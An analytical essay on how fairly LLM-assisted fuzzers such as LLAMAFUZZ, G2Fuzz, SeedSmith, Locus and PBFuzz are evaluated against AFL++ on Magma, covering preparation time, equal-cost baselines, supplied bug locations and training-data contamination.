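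Six hours of training is a quarter of a one-day trial. At the rate SDLLMFuzz reports for longer runs, six more hours of fuzzing would add about 2% to 3% to a bug count, roughly as much as LLAMAFUZZ's pooled lead over AFL++. This estimate is only a guide to the scale, because it combines figures from two experiments and treats an hour on a GPU like an hour on an ordinary processor. It also counts all the training against one trial, whereas spreading it over ten trials would add 36 minutes to each.

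G2Fuzz needs much less preparation. FuzzBench runs fuzzers without an internet connection, so Kunpeng Zhang and colleagues generated G2Fuzz's files in advance. This took an average of 163 to 925 seconds per program, or at most about 1% of the running time. They also found that another 45 minutes of fuzzing wouldn't have raised G2Fuzz's median coverage by even one branch on any of the 11 programs. I find that uniformity surprising, but the preparation was too short to matter much anyway. They don't say whether the Magma trials counted the preparation time.

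The extra starting files matter more than the time spent making them. The FuzzBench version of G2Fuzz did not use the model after fuzzing began, so the evaluation compared AFL++ with essentially the same fuzzer starting from extra files. G2Fuzz had the better average rank, 2.15 against 2.79, but this is evidence for a larger corpus, not for using a model during fuzzing.

Kunpeng Zhang and colleagues also counted the new "paths" that G2Fuzz found on ten UNIFUZZ programs by mutating files from its first generators and from its modified ones. The first generators' files led to 82,001 paths and the modified generators' files to 141,340, but 109,381 of the latter were in one program, the video tool ffmpeg. On the other nine programs, the totals were 67,398 for the first generators and 31,959 for the modified ones. Path counts are a poor measure of coverage, but on most of these programs a large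 part of G2Fuzz's benefit seems to come from the first generators' files, which plain AFL++ could also have used.

One way to account for preparation is to include it in the time limit. *Fuzzwise* (2025), which compares ways of creating starting files for Java and Python code, gave each method five minutes per piece of code, including the time spent generating files. Under the same rule, LLAMAFUZZ would have only 18 hours left for fuzzing in a single one-day trial. It would lose less time per trial in a test of repeated use, since the trained model can be reused on the same target.

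### Equal time, equal executions or equal money

Most evaluations give each fuzzer the same number of hours. This suits a user with a deadline, but it favours tools that use more hardware per hour. LLAMAFUZZ's model runs on a GPU alongside the fuzzer, while plain AFL++ gets no extra hardware. LLAMAFUZZ is AFL++ with a model added, so Zhang and colleagues argue that any improvement over AFL++ is due to the model. But the improvement could also come from the extra computing power, since using it to run more copies of AFL++ might have found more bugs too.

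Vadayath and colleagues avoided part of this problem when they evaluated AIJon. They ran it alongside a copy of ordinary AFL++, as IJON's inventors recommend, so they gave the baseline two fuzzers as well. If the baseline had run only one, readers couldn't have told whether any advantage came from the annotations or the extra fuzzer.

Experimenters can also let each fuzzer run the target the same number of times. This measures how useful the average input is, but it ignores how long the input took to make, so it favours slow tools. Kunpeng Zhang and colleagues tested a version of G2Fuzz in which the model did all the mutation. In 24 hours on exiv2, a program that reads image metadata, it made only 7,643 runs and covered 2,126 edges, while AFL++ covered 4,965. If the experimenters had stopped every fuzzer after 7,643 runs, which a fast one can finish within a minute or so, the model-only version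 might have come first, despite doing worse over the full 24 hours. Its model use also cost $17.80, compared with $0.08 for the normal version of G2Fuzz with GPT-3.5.

Comparing tools at equal cost comes closest to what most users care about, but the result depends on prices. A day of G2Fuzz cost up to $0.20 for GPT-3.5 and up to $12.71 for GPT-4. If a processor core rents for 4 cents an hour, $0.20 would buy AFL++ five more hours on one core, and $12.71 would buy 13 more days. If an A100 rents for $1.50 an hour, six hours of training and a day of fuzzing with LLAMAFUZZ on one A100 would cost $45, enough for 47 more days of AFL++ on one core.

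Wolff and colleagues cite earlier work in which each further step in coverage required exponentially more inputs, so AFL++ with 47 extra days would find far fewer than 48 times as many bugs. But it would need to find only two more bugs to overtake LLAMAFUZZ's pooled count on Magma.

Including human work in the comparison favours SeedAIchemy. Each of its search modules runs for at most an hour, and using the model costs about $0.06 per corpus. Searching the web archive adds a few cents. A separate program then removes files that add no coverage, which can be slow. Magma's corpus took considerable human effort, although nobody seems to have recorded how much. If the alternative is a day of an expert's time, triggering 96% as many bugs for a few cents is a good result.

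### Which version of AFL++?

AFL++'s comparison logging option, CmpLog, turns on RedQueen, which copies values from the program's comparisons into the input. Kunpeng Zhang and colleagues ran AFL++ in four configurations on the ten UNIFUZZ programs. The table shows the total number of apparent bugs. The researchers identified these bugs by grouping crashes, so the totals are less reliable than Magma's counts.

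| Fuzzer | Apparent bugs |
|---|---|
| AFL++ with AFLFast's file selection | 66 |
| AFL++ with MOPT's choice of mutations | 69 |
| AFL++ with priority for rarely covered code | 70 |
| AFL++ with comparison logging | 111 |
| G2Fuzz with GPT-3.5 | 132 |
| G2Fuzz with GPT-4 | 143 |

With GPT-4, G2Fuzz found 29% more apparent bugs than AFL++ with comparison logging, and 117% more than AFL++ with AFLFast's file selection. The 29% figure is fairer because G2Fuzz also used comparison logging. On these programs, AFL++ found at least 41 more apparent bugs with comparison logging than in any other configuration, and G2Fuzz with GPT-4 found another 32. A less careful evaluation could have left comparison logging out of the baseline, which would have made the whole difference look like the model's contribution.

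Even if both sides leave comparison logging off, the results may overstate the value of a model, because comparison logging can solve some of the same problems. Zhang and colleagues illustrate LLAMAFUZZ's strengths with a PNG image, which must begin with eight fixed bytes. Ordinary mutation damaged those bytes, so the program would reject the file, whereas the model kept them intact. Comparison logging can often restore such fixed values, which would reduce the model's advantage. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they switched it on.

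The LLAMAFUZZ paper used a newer version of AFL++ than the one Magma supplies, which makes that baseline stronger, but took MOPT-AFL, Honggfuzz and FairFuzz from Magma unchanged. LLAMAFUZZ's larger leads over those three may therefore partly reflect several years of improvements to AFL++, and only the comparison with AFL++ gives much evidence about the model's effect.

### What 150 papers left out

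These problems all predate language models. Klees and colleagues found in 2018 that nine of 32 papers described their starting files as valid but gave no details. Schloegel and colleagues later reviewed 150 papers, chosen at random from 289 at leading conferences. The table shows the problems most relevant to a fair comparison.

| Problem | Papers out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Didn't disclose the starting files | 75 |
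| Left unclear whether all fuzzers had the same files | 45 |
| Gave fuzzers different files | 8 |
| Left unclear whether computing resources were equal | 23 |
| Gave fuzzers unequal computing resources | 8 |
| Omitted at least one relevant leading fuzzer | 30 |
| Omitted the fuzzer the new one was built on | 4 |
| Used fewer than ten trials in some experiment | 83 |
| Used no statistical test | 94 |

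Missing information was much more common than demonstrably unfair treatment. Eight papers used different files, and in three of them a fuzzer's design or limitations made this necessary. Eight had unequal resources, and in four of those the new fuzzer had preparation time that the trial didn't count. That was rare among the 150 papers, but it is normal for LLM-assisted fuzzers, since many of them train a model, or use one to generate or annotate something, before fuzzing starts.

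Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers, but couldn't fully confirm any paper's claims. They chose papers that had caught their attention, so this doesn't mean that most fuzzing papers would fail. Three of the cases are useful to know about when reading about an LLM-assisted fuzzer.

The first is PolyFuzz, which tests programs written in more than one language. Its published files included 58 starting files for testing an image library with PolyFuzz and 39 for testing it with Atheris, a competing fuzzer. Before any fuzzing, PolyFuzz's set covered 814 edges and Atheris's covered 218. PolyFuzz's developers replied that they had used the same files for every fuzzer in the original evaluation, but they hadn't kept those files, so nobody can check this.

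FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for the JavaScript engines in web browsers, illustrates the risk of an outdated baseline. Its developers reported 16% to 33% more coverage than Fuzzilli, the tool they had built on. When Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less than Fuzzilli. They suspect that the original comparison used an old version of Fuzzilli but couldn't confirm it.

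DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide how often to apply each kind of mutation. Schloegel and colleagues replaced the algorithm's choices with random ones and found no significant difference in coverage, which cast doubt on whether the algorithm deserved credit for DARWIN's performance. A similar test of LLAMAFUZZ would keep its queue, which prioritizes inputs from the model, but fill it with inputs that take little compute to produce, such as the training files. If the score stayed the same, the model's mutations would not be the reason for the improvement.

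Schloegel and colleagues recommend starting all fuzzers from the same files, publishing those files, and reporting how much code they cover before fuzzing. They recommend testing with either uninformative files or several sets of files. They also recommend running at least ten trials of at least 24 hours each, using statistical tests, and testing each new component separately.

Later LLM-assisted work follows this advice unevenly. SeedAIchemy's developers cite the review and follow most of it, using four corpora, ten trials, confidence intervals and significance tests. *SeedSmith* also compares several sets of files while keeping the fuzzers the same. The AIJon evaluation, co-written by Moritz Schloegel, used ten trials and equal numbers of fuzzer copies, and compared the model's annotations with human-written ones. The G2Fuzz evaluation used a strong baseline and tested the tool's components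 separately, but ran only five trials on Magma. LLAMAFUZZ's developers gave AFL++ a second corpus in some of their coverage tests, but on Magma they used one corpus per target and probably ran only three trials of LLAMAFUZZ itself.

In the LLAMAFUZZ, G2Fuzz and AIJon evaluations, AFL++ got no extra processor time to make up for the resources the AI-assisted side spent on a model. A baseline with extra time would be easy to add, since it requires only running more copies of AFL++ or running it for longer.

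## What changes when the tool is told where the bug is?

Tools being compared may differ in the information they get, as well as in their starting files or processor time. Some LLM-assisted tools are told which function contains the planted bug, or even what condition triggers it. SeedSmith is told the function, and its developers report that it made AFL++ 11.5 times faster on average across 23 Magma bugs. Nearly all of that average comes from five bugs that a model-written file triggered before any fuzzing began.

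### Finding a bug and triggering a known one

LLAMAFUZZ, G2Fuzz and plain AFL++ search a program for whatever bugs it contains, which is discovery. A directed fuzzer also receives a target location in the code. *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) defines the directed fuzzer's goal as producing, as quickly as possible, an input that crashes the program at that location. If the bug is already known, this is reproduction. Directed fuzzing is useful for tasks such as checking whether a code-analysis tool's warning is real or whether a fix works.

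Magma suits this kind of test because it records where every planted bug is. Of the 45 papers that Hazimeh and colleagues list as using Magma, 12 are about directed fuzzing, more than any other topic.

AFLGo, the first directed fuzzer, estimates from the program's structure how far each block of code is from the target. It then spends more effort on input files that bring the program closer to it. The estimate can be wrong, because some programs choose which function to call only while they are running. An input that gets close to the target also may not contain the values that trigger the bug.

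Knowing a bug's location doesn't guarantee an advantage. In tests on Magma, *PBFuzz* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that AFLGo, which is told where to look, triggered 41 bugs, while AFL++ with comparison logging triggered 49 without that information. *LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues) partly attributes such results to old code, because popular directed fuzzers descend from AFLGo and lack optimizations that modern fuzzers depend on.

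A language model can do more with a location, because it can read the code there and work backwards to an input.

### SeedSmith's 23 bugs

SeedSmith divides that work between two models. Claude Sonnet 4 gets the driver and the source code of the faulty function, searches the rest of the program, and writes an analysis of how to reach the function and make it crash. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, then writes a Python script that generates files. SeedSmith runs those files on the target with a sanitizer, returns the result to the model, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. An ordinary fuzzer then uses the files as its starting files.

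For each bug, the developers gave the tool the first function on the crash's stack trace, which lists the functions active when the program failed. That trace exists only if someone has already triggered the bug, so *SeedSmith* describes the experiment as "N-day reproduction", meaning the reproduction of known bugs.

The 23 bugs come from eight Magma targets. They are the ones shared by two earlier evaluations of directed fuzzers, one of which confirmed that the bug locations were reachable. The developers ran ten 24-hour trials with each of four fuzzers: AFL++, FairFuzz, AFLGo and AFLRun, a newer directed fuzzer. In the table, "default" means starting files from OSS-Fuzz, and "combined" means those files plus SeedSmith's. The bug counts come from the published trigger times.

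| Fuzzer | Bugs triggered, default | Bugs triggered, combined | Published average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 17 | 19 | 11.51 |
| FairFuzz | 8 | 10 | 12.29 |
| AFLGo | 15 | 17 | 14.66 |
| AFLRun | 20 | 22 | 13.15 |

Across the four fuzzers combined, the number of bugs triggered rose from 20 to 22. One of the two extra bugs, PDF011, is well supported because a model-written file triggered it immediately. The other, SQL013, is much less certain. Only AFLRun triggered it, with an average time of 23.25 hours and a p-value of 0.18, which is consistent with a single success in ten trials.

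With the model-written files alone, the fuzzers triggered 19 bugs, one fewer than with the default files. They missed four bugs that they triggered with the combined files, but FairFuzz triggered PDF021 in an average of 2.16 hours. No fuzzer triggered that bug with the combined files, so adding more starting files can also divert a fuzzer's effort away from a bug.

AFL++ with SeedSmith's files beat AFLGo, as the developers point out, but AFL++ was already two bugs ahead with the default files.

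### Where the 11.5-fold average comes from

The published speedup is a geometric mean. For each bug, the developers divide the average trigger time with the default files by the time with the combined files. They then multiply the ratios together and take the nth root:

```
average speedup = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)
```

This kind of mean usually keeps one large ratio from dominating, but SeedSmith's ratios are enormous. The developers count an immediate trigger as one second and a bug that no trial triggered as 24 hours, so PDF011 has a ratio of 86,400.

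The five immediate triggers (PDF011, PDF018, SQL020, TIF014 and XML003) multiply the average for AFL++ by 10.4. The other 18 bugs multiply it by 1.11, and the product is the published 11.5. The average depends heavily on the choice of one second, as the next table shows. Only the figure for one second comes from the paper. The others are recalculated from the developers' trigger times.

| Time assigned to each immediate trigger | Average speedup for AFL++ |
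|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 19.0 |
| 1 second, as published | 11.5 |
| 60 seconds | 4.7 |
| 678 seconds, the average preparation time | 2.8 |
| Five bugs left out | 1.1 |

The 678 seconds are the average time SeedSmith spent per bug analysing the code and writing files. The result is still 2.8 when the time listed for each of the five bugs replaces the average. It is 2.7 when the preparation time is added to every bug that AFL++ triggered with SeedSmith's files, as a strict comparison would require.

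The published average for AFL++ also doesn't match the method described. According to the paper, the developers excluded bugs that the fuzzer triggered with neither set of files, because the ratio is undefined. Excluding the three such bugs for AFL++ gives an average of 16.6, but the published figure is 11.5, which is correct only if each of the three counts as a ratio of 1. The published averages for the other three fuzzers also depend on counting such bugs as 1. This made SeedSmith's reported speedups smaller than they would have been if the bugs had been excluded.

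On the 18 bugs without an immediate trigger, the average speedup from using the combined files instead of the default ones was 1.14 for AFL++ and 1.06 for FairFuzz. The directed fuzzers gained more, averaging 1.8 for AFLGo and 2.2 for AFLRun, but a few bugs account for most of that gain. For example, AFLRun's average time for the libtiff bug TIF008 fell from 17.43 hours to about five minutes. With the combined files, the number of these bugs triggered rose from 16 to 17 for AFLRun, fell from seven to five for FairFuzz, and stayed at 14 for AFL++ and 12 for AFLGo.

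The developers write that SeedSmith was significantly faster for AFL++ on ten bugs. This matches the number of bugs on which either the combined files or the model-written files alone were significantly faster. The paper normally uses "SeedSmith" to mean the combined files, which were significantly faster on seven bugs: the five immediate triggers and two libtiff bugs.

SeedSmith's main result is that models took minutes to write files that trigger five of 23 known bugs. This doesn't show that SeedSmith speeds up AFL++ in general.

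### How repeatable are the immediate triggers?

The paper calls these five results "one-shot", but the triggering file may not have been the model's first attempt. The published costs and times are consistent with about three code analyses and thirty rounds of file writing per bug. SeedSmith did this work before the 24-hour period began.

The ten trials are also weak evidence that the models would succeed again. The cost figures suggest that the developers generated one set of files per bug and reused it in every trial. If so, a file that triggers a bug in the first trial will trigger it in the other nine, and the p-value will be below 0.01 even if the model produced that file by luck.

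The developers' tests of SeedSmith's components show that its successes aren't stable. They repeated the work on eight bugs, three of which the full tool had triggered immediately. When they replaced its code search with a plain text search, it triggered two immediately, including SND017, which the full tool had not triggered immediately. When they withheld the map of which functions call which, it triggered none immediately. But a model doesn't always need that map, since SeedSmith succeeded on PDF018 and SQL020 without one. Generating ten separate sets of files per bug would show how much of this variation is chance.

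That experiment would be affordable. SeedSmith cost $5.28 per bug on average and $121.38 for all 23. The developers write that even the most expensive bug, at $12.01, cost less than an hour of computing. That comparison understates SeedSmith's relative cost, because each fuzzing trial used only one processor core. At 4 cents per core-hour, $5.28 would pay for another five and a half days of fuzzing with AFL++ on one core.

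For someone with one crash to reproduce, $5.28 and 11 minutes is little to spend. But if nobody knew which of a library's 1,000 functions were faulty, running SeedSmith on all of them, one after another, would cost about $5,280 and take nearly eight days at the same averages. If it failed to crash a function, that wouldn't prove the function safe.

### Nineteen bugs against eight

SeedSmith's developers also compare it with Locus, another LLM-assisted tool for directed fuzzing. They report that AFL++ triggered 19 of the 23 bugs with SeedSmith and eight with Locus. AFLGo triggered 17 with SeedSmith and seven with Locus.

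These totals are misleading because the comparison has Locus results for only eight of the 23 bugs and counts the other 15 as misses for Locus. With either SeedSmith or Locus, AFL++ triggered all eight bugs that have Locus results, and AFLGo triggered seven of them. SeedSmith was faster, though, on seven of the eight with AFL++, including three that triggered immediately, and on all seven that AFLGo triggered.

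*Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 28 Magma bugs, ten of which are among SeedSmith's 23. The comparison covers eight bugs, including only five of those ten. The other three don't appear in the *Locus* paper's tables, so SeedSmith's developers may have worked from other material, such as Locus's code.

Locus changes the target program instead of the starting files. A model, o3-mini by default, looks for conditions that must hold before the bug can be triggered, and adds checks for them earlier in the program. If an input fails a check, the run stops, which saves time. An input that passes has taken a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it. A wrong check could reject inputs that trigger the bug, so Locus tries to catch such mistakes with symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknown and works out what values would lead down each path.

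Locus gets more information than SeedSmith because it receives the fault condition from Magma's canary as well as the bug's location. Zhu and colleagues ran ten 24-hour trials per bug and report that Locus made AFL++ 15.3 times faster on average. This is an arithmetic mean, which a single bug can dominate. For one libsndfile bug, SND006, the time fell from 7,026 seconds to 24, a 290-fold speedup. The median speedup, calculated from the published ratios, is 2.1, and the geometric mean is 3.5.

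The trigger times also exclude preparation, which averaged 498 seconds for libsndfile bugs. Adding it would reduce the speedup on SND006 to about 13-fold. But Locus cost much less than SeedSmith, at an average of $0.72 per bug.

AFL++ triggered all 28 bugs with or without Locus, so Locus only made it faster. Locus also helped weaker fuzzers trigger more bugs. AFLGo triggered five more, while AFL triggered four new ones but missed one it had triggered without Locus.

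The two evaluations conflict on whether Locus helps AFL++. Zhu and colleagues found that AFL++ was faster with Locus on all 28 bugs, whereas in SeedSmith's comparison it was slower with Locus on five of eight. The results for plain AFL++ also differ. It took an average of 14 minutes to trigger SND017 in one evaluation and 12.6 hours in the other, a 54-fold gap that different processors alone are unlikely to explain. Until somebody finds the cause, speedups from the two papers can't be compared.

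### Giving an agent the fault condition

Zeng and colleagues' tool, PBFuzz, relies much less on conventional fuzzing. An AI agent reads the code, proposes how to trigger the bug, and writes an input generator with adjustable settings. The tool tries the combinations of settings the agent considers most promising, then samples others. If none works, the agent uses a debugger's records to see where its reasoning failed and tries again.

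Zeng and colleagues give PBFuzz's score as 57 bugs in their abstract and 59 of 129 in their introduction. Both are well above the 49 that AFL++ triggered with comparison logging. PBFuzz had one 30-minute trial, while AFL++ and the other fuzzers had ten 24-hour trials. The median time to trigger a bug was 339 seconds for PBFuzz and 8,680 seconds for AFL++. PBFuzz's model use cost $1.83 per bug.

PBFuzz triggered 57 bugs, including 17 that no other fuzzer triggered. AFL++ could have triggered at most the other 40, so it must have triggered at least nine bugs that PBFuzz missed, or at least seven if we use PBFuzz's higher score of 59. Using both tools would therefore find more bugs than using either one.

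PBFuzz received each bug's fault condition from Magma's canary, along with signals showing whether an input had reached or triggered the bug. It therefore used the benchmark's answers in its search, while AFL++ had to look for every bug in the program without them. The times aren't quite comparable either, because PBFuzz works on one bug at a time and a single AFL++ run can trigger many.

Knowing the bugs' locations and fault conditions doesn't by itself explain PBFuzz's result, because AIJon's models had the same information and AIJon did no better than AFL++. One difference is that AIJon's models only annotated the code, whereas PBFuzz's agent wrote a generator and learned from its failures.

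A libxml2 bug shows why those attempts matter. Magma's starting files already reached the faulty code, but AFL++ triggered the bug in only six of ten trials, after about 20 hours. An off-the-shelf agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained the fault but stopped after 15 inputs without triggering the bug. PBFuzz triggered it on its 156th attempt. Across Magma, inputs that a model produced in a single step triggered 16 of 129 bugs.

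How realistic this help is depends on the user. Someone checking a warning may know the suspicious line but not the exact fault condition. To test whether a model could supply that condition, Zhu and colleagues gave Locus the developers' fixes, which exist only after someone has found the bug. Locus reproduced Magma's condition for 27 of 28 bugs, and its condition for the other bug was arguably more precise than Magma's.

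Testing a tool with and without information about the bug would show how much of its success comes from that information and how much from its method. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports such a test of its tool, PoVGen, on archived bugs from ARVO. PoVGen beat the fuzzers both with and without information from the fix. The best fuzzer reproduced 50.2% of the bugs, pooled over three one-week runs. A similar test of PBFuzz on Magma could withhold first the fault condition and then the location.

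### Smaller gains from other kinds of guidance

RANDLUZZ starts from a bug report, which may describe the bug's cause as well as its location. According to *Fuzzing*, RANDLUZZ's model-written starting files made four directed fuzzers 2.1 to 4.8 times faster on average. The likely reason is that the files start the fuzzers closer to the bug, as a small experiment with AFLGo on an image-conversion program illustrates. AFLGo never triggered a certain bug in four runs of a day each when it started from a blank image of the wrong format. When it started from a file that already reached the faulty function, it triggered the bug in two of four runs, after about five and eight hours.

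Zhang and Zhang's tool, Staczzer, uses a model to predict which functions will be active when the bug occurs. The fuzzer then prioritizes files whose runs include more of the predicted calls. On 41 known bugs outside Magma, Staczzer was 2.13 to 3.14 times faster on average than five other fuzzers, including AFLGo and G2Fuzz. Zhang and Zhang found that the model's predictions worked almost as well as the true lists of functions. This is useful because a tester investigating a suspected bug has no crash to take the true list from.

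### From a suspicious place to a new bug

Directed tools can also discover bugs if something else proposes where to look. Zhu and colleagues used Locus in 42 tests on the media player VLC and two libraries, targeting places that a code-analysis tool had flagged or where developers had fixed earlier bugs. The tests ran for 24 hours each and found seven new bugs. Plain AFL++ later found only two of those seven, but this comparison favours Locus because it leaves out any bugs that only plain AFL++ would have found.

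Zhang and Zhang similarly aimed Staczzer at old fixes in current software and found ten new vulnerabilities and two incomplete fixes. SeedSmith also needs a companion tool to propose functions, and its developers used one when they entered it in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. In all these cases, the number of new bugs found depends partly on how good the proposed locations are. The Magma scores of SeedSmith, Locus and PBFuzz don't reflect this, because the experimenters supplied a correct location every time.

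## Could the model already have known the planted bugs?

An experimenter can hide a bug's location from a fuzzer, but not from a language model that learned it in training. All of Magma's bugs are old ones that developers fixed in public. Anyone can read the fixes and many of the reports, and some reports include a file that triggers the bug. A model that has memorized such a file gets the same Magma score as one that works out how to trigger the bug, but memorization doesn't help with a bug that nobody has reported yet.

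Researchers call it contamination when information about the planted bugs was in a model's training data or the model can look it up during a test. Contamination can inflate the score of an LLM-assisted fuzzer, but hardly that of plain AFL++, which doesn't learn from bug reports or look them up.

### What is public about a Magma bug?

The patches that plant the bugs are in Magma's public repository. HexHive also collects triggering inputs when public bug reports include them. On Magma's homepage, Hazimeh and colleagues write that most of the original reports mention the same driver programs that Magma uses, so a triggering input that the model remembered would often work with the driver unchanged.

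Copies of Magma and explanations of its bugs have also spread beyond the original repository. By September 2025, Hazimeh and colleagues had counted 286 citations of Magma and 108 forks, which are copies of the repository in other people's accounts. Some papers explain individual bugs, as Zhang and colleagues do when they give the public catalogue number of the libxml2 bug XML006 and describe how its overflow happens. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) reused Magma's bugs to test whether models can spot faulty code, and used the patches and canaries to establish each bug's cause.

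Reproducing a memorized input exactly wouldn't always trigger the bug. When Riom and colleagues tried 32 known inputs on the latest releases, 15 no longer triggered their bugs. But a model that had memorized the cause of a bug could still adapt the input.

This information can reach a tool by four routes, and each needs its own check:

| Route | What the tool could get | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
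| Pretraining, the model's initial training on text and code | Reports, fixes, trigger files, Magma's patches | Test on bugs published after the training data ends |
| Fine-tuning, further training for the task | Trigger files from earlier fuzzing runs | Run the training files on Magma and remove any that trigger a bug |
| Searches during the test | Trigger files and patches on the web | Block the search or restrict it to older material |
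| Source code that the model reads | Locations and fault conditions in the canaries | Give the model a copy without canaries |

### Signs of memory in other benchmarks

The direct measurements of memorization come from benchmarks other than Magma. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) examined five collections of real bugs using open models whose predictions they could inspect. For comparison, they collected code from 2024 that was unlikely to be in the models' training data.

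They first checked whether the programs were in TheStack, a public collection of source code that several models trained on. It contained 80% of the repositories behind Defects4J, a popular set of Java bugs, and 65% of those behind BugsC++, the closest of the five benchmarks to Magma in programming language. Models trained on TheStack were therefore likely exposed to many of these programs, but a model doesn't memorize all of its training data.

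They then measured how predictable each model found the fixed source files. The measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

```
NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)
```

A token is a short piece of text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A score near zero means the model gave every correct token a probability close to 1. The oldest model, codegen-multi, scored 0.15 on Defects4J and 5.63 times higher on new Java code. These scores mean that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 86% on Defects4J and 43% on the new code.

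In a third test, the models had to continue a file by five tokens. On Defects4J, codegen-multi reproduced 82% of these sequences exactly, 34 percentage points more than on new code. In one case it completed a long stretch of a fixed file word for word, including the developers' comments, which is strong evidence of memorization.

Llama 3.1, a newer family of models, showed far less difference between benchmarks. Ramos and colleagues suggest that it was less prone to memorizing any one file because its training set was much larger. They also warn that the five-token test can miss memorization, because a single misplaced line break makes a correct continuation count as wrong.

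These tests check for memory of fixed source code, but a fuzzer needs an input, and models have probably seen some kinds of input more than others. A bug report can include a short XML file or SQL query in its text, but a triggering image or audio file is usually an attachment that never becomes training text. The three bugs that only LLAMAFUZZ triggered (SQL003, XML002 and XML006) are all in programs that read text, which is a little suspicious. But language models also handle text better than binary data, which would produce the same pattern without any memory of the bugs.

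How much contamination can raise a score depends on how strongly the model was exposed to the test examples. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports an experiment that added 20% to 100% of the test examples to the training data of a model that detects vulnerable code. The model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed bugs and false alarms, rose almost linearly with the share added. However, the model went through the leaked examples ten times, which is much more exposure than a model would get from one bug report in a huge training set. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites an analysis in which success rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked programming tasks than on others, though the typical gap was smaller.

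The overlap can also be small. *VulKey* (2026), which introduces a tool for repairing vulnerabilities, used the StarCoder model because its makers let people search its training data. Only 13 of the 435 test samples overlapped with that data, and the tool correctly repaired two of the 13. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run this search for GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, two of the models in the Magma evaluations.

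### LLAMAFUZZ's training files

Zhang and colleagues faced a second source of contamination because they fine-tuned their model on files from past FuzzBench experiments and AFL++ runs. If any of that fuzzing used a program containing one of Magma's bugs, the training examples could have included a file that triggers the bug.

As precautions, they mixed noise into the examples to discourage the model from repeating them and excluded the "seeds used in evaluation". If that means Magma's starting files, the exclusion does little against leaked triggers because, according to HexHive, before each trial Magma's script already deletes any starting file that triggers a bug or crashes the program.

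In one coverage test, AFL++ received a trimmed selection of LLAMAFUZZ's fine-tuning files, which served as a control. If LLAMAFUZZ were only replaying those files, AFL++ should have done at least as well with them. LLAMAFUZZ still covered significantly more branches on seven of nine drivers, so replay can't explain most of its lead in coverage.

But the experiment measured coverage on programs outside Magma. A single remembered file can trigger a bug while adding almost nothing to coverage, and the trimming may have removed that file from AFL++'s selection. The control also doesn't test memory from pretraining, because AFL++ can't be given everything Llama 2 was pretrained on. AFL++ had slightly lower coverage on two drivers despite the extra files, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a sign that the training and test data didn't overlap. That is weak evidence, because they also say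 the drop may be random.

A more direct check would be to run all 10,000 or so fine-tuning examples for a target on Magma, whose canaries would record every planted bug that a training file triggers. This would take a few minutes, since a fuzzer can run hundreds of files per second.

Memory from pretraining is less likely to matter for LLAMAFUZZ than for most tools. LLAMAFUZZ gives its model a file and the name of the format, but no source code or bug number, so the input contains little that could prompt recall of a particular bug report. SeedSmith gives its models the name and code of the faulty function, which is a much stronger cue.

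### Trigger files on the web

SeedAIchemy may download trigger files, so it could have them even if its model never memorized them. Security experts often include files that triggered past bugs when they build a corpus by hand. One of SeedAIchemy's modules imitates this by collecting files attached to bug reports on Ubuntu's Launchpad and Red Hat's Bugzilla. Another module copies GitHub repositories, including some meant for software testing. After fixing a bug, developers often add the file that exposed it to their tests, so this module could collect trigger files too.

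The developers removed every file that immediately crashed the target, but *SeedAIchemy* concedes that this may not rule out a "time-traveling" advantage, in which a file from after a bug's discovery helps the fuzzer find that bug. For instance, a file that triggered the bug in an older release but doesn't crash the newer one would pass the filter, and a small mutation might make it work again.

Whether this makes a comparison unfair depends on the other corpus. Magma's own starting files come mostly from the projects' repositories and may contain similar near misses, so comparing SeedAIchemy's files with them is reasonably fair in this respect. G2Fuzz's model wrote its files without such help from the web, so part of SeedAIchemy's lead over them could come from old bug reports.

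Nobody knows how large that part is, because the developers didn't test the modules separately. A simple first test would leave out the bug-tracker search, although the GitHub and web searches could still find some of the same files. A stricter test would use only a web archive collected before any of the planted bugs had been reported. SeedAIchemy's archive module searched a collection from early 2025, years after all of Magma's bugs had become public.

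### Canaries in the source code

A model that reads Magma's source code may not need to remember the bugs or look them up online, because the canaries show where each bug is and what triggers it. Korda and Evron describe a similar flaw in the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of more than 80,000 small test programs. Its file names include the type of vulnerability, so a model can give the right answer without analysing the code.

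LLAMAFUZZ and SeedAIchemy avoid this problem because their models don't read the target's source code. The experimenters openly supplied the fault conditions to Locus, PBFuzz and AIJon, so the models would have learned little from a visible canary.

SeedSmith is the doubtful case. Its agent is supposed to work out the crash condition by searching the program's code, but the search tool returns whole functions, so the agent could simply read the condition if the canaries were still there. *SeedSmith* lists the steps for preparing a target as indexing its functions, mapping which functions call which, and compiling it with a sanitizer. Removing canaries isn't among them, though the developers may have done it separately. Unless they confirm that they did, readers can't tell whether the agent worked out the conditions for the five bugs its files triggered immediately or read them in the canaries.

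Experimenters can easily fix this by showing the model a copy of the program without canaries and running the fuzzer on the copy that has them. They should also remove from the model's copy any variables that porters added for the canaries, since these point to the values that matter. Running the tool once with each copy would show how much the canaries and their variables had helped the model.

### Knowledge that a fuzzer is supposed to have

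A model's prior knowledge of these programs is contamination when it helps only with the bug in the benchmark. Knowledge of the PNG format, by contrast, helps with any program that reads PNG files, including one nobody has tested before. Such general knowledge is largely what users want from an LLM-assisted fuzzer. A model can also legitimately use the fact that image libraries often mishandle extreme dimensions, even if it learned this from reports of old bugs.

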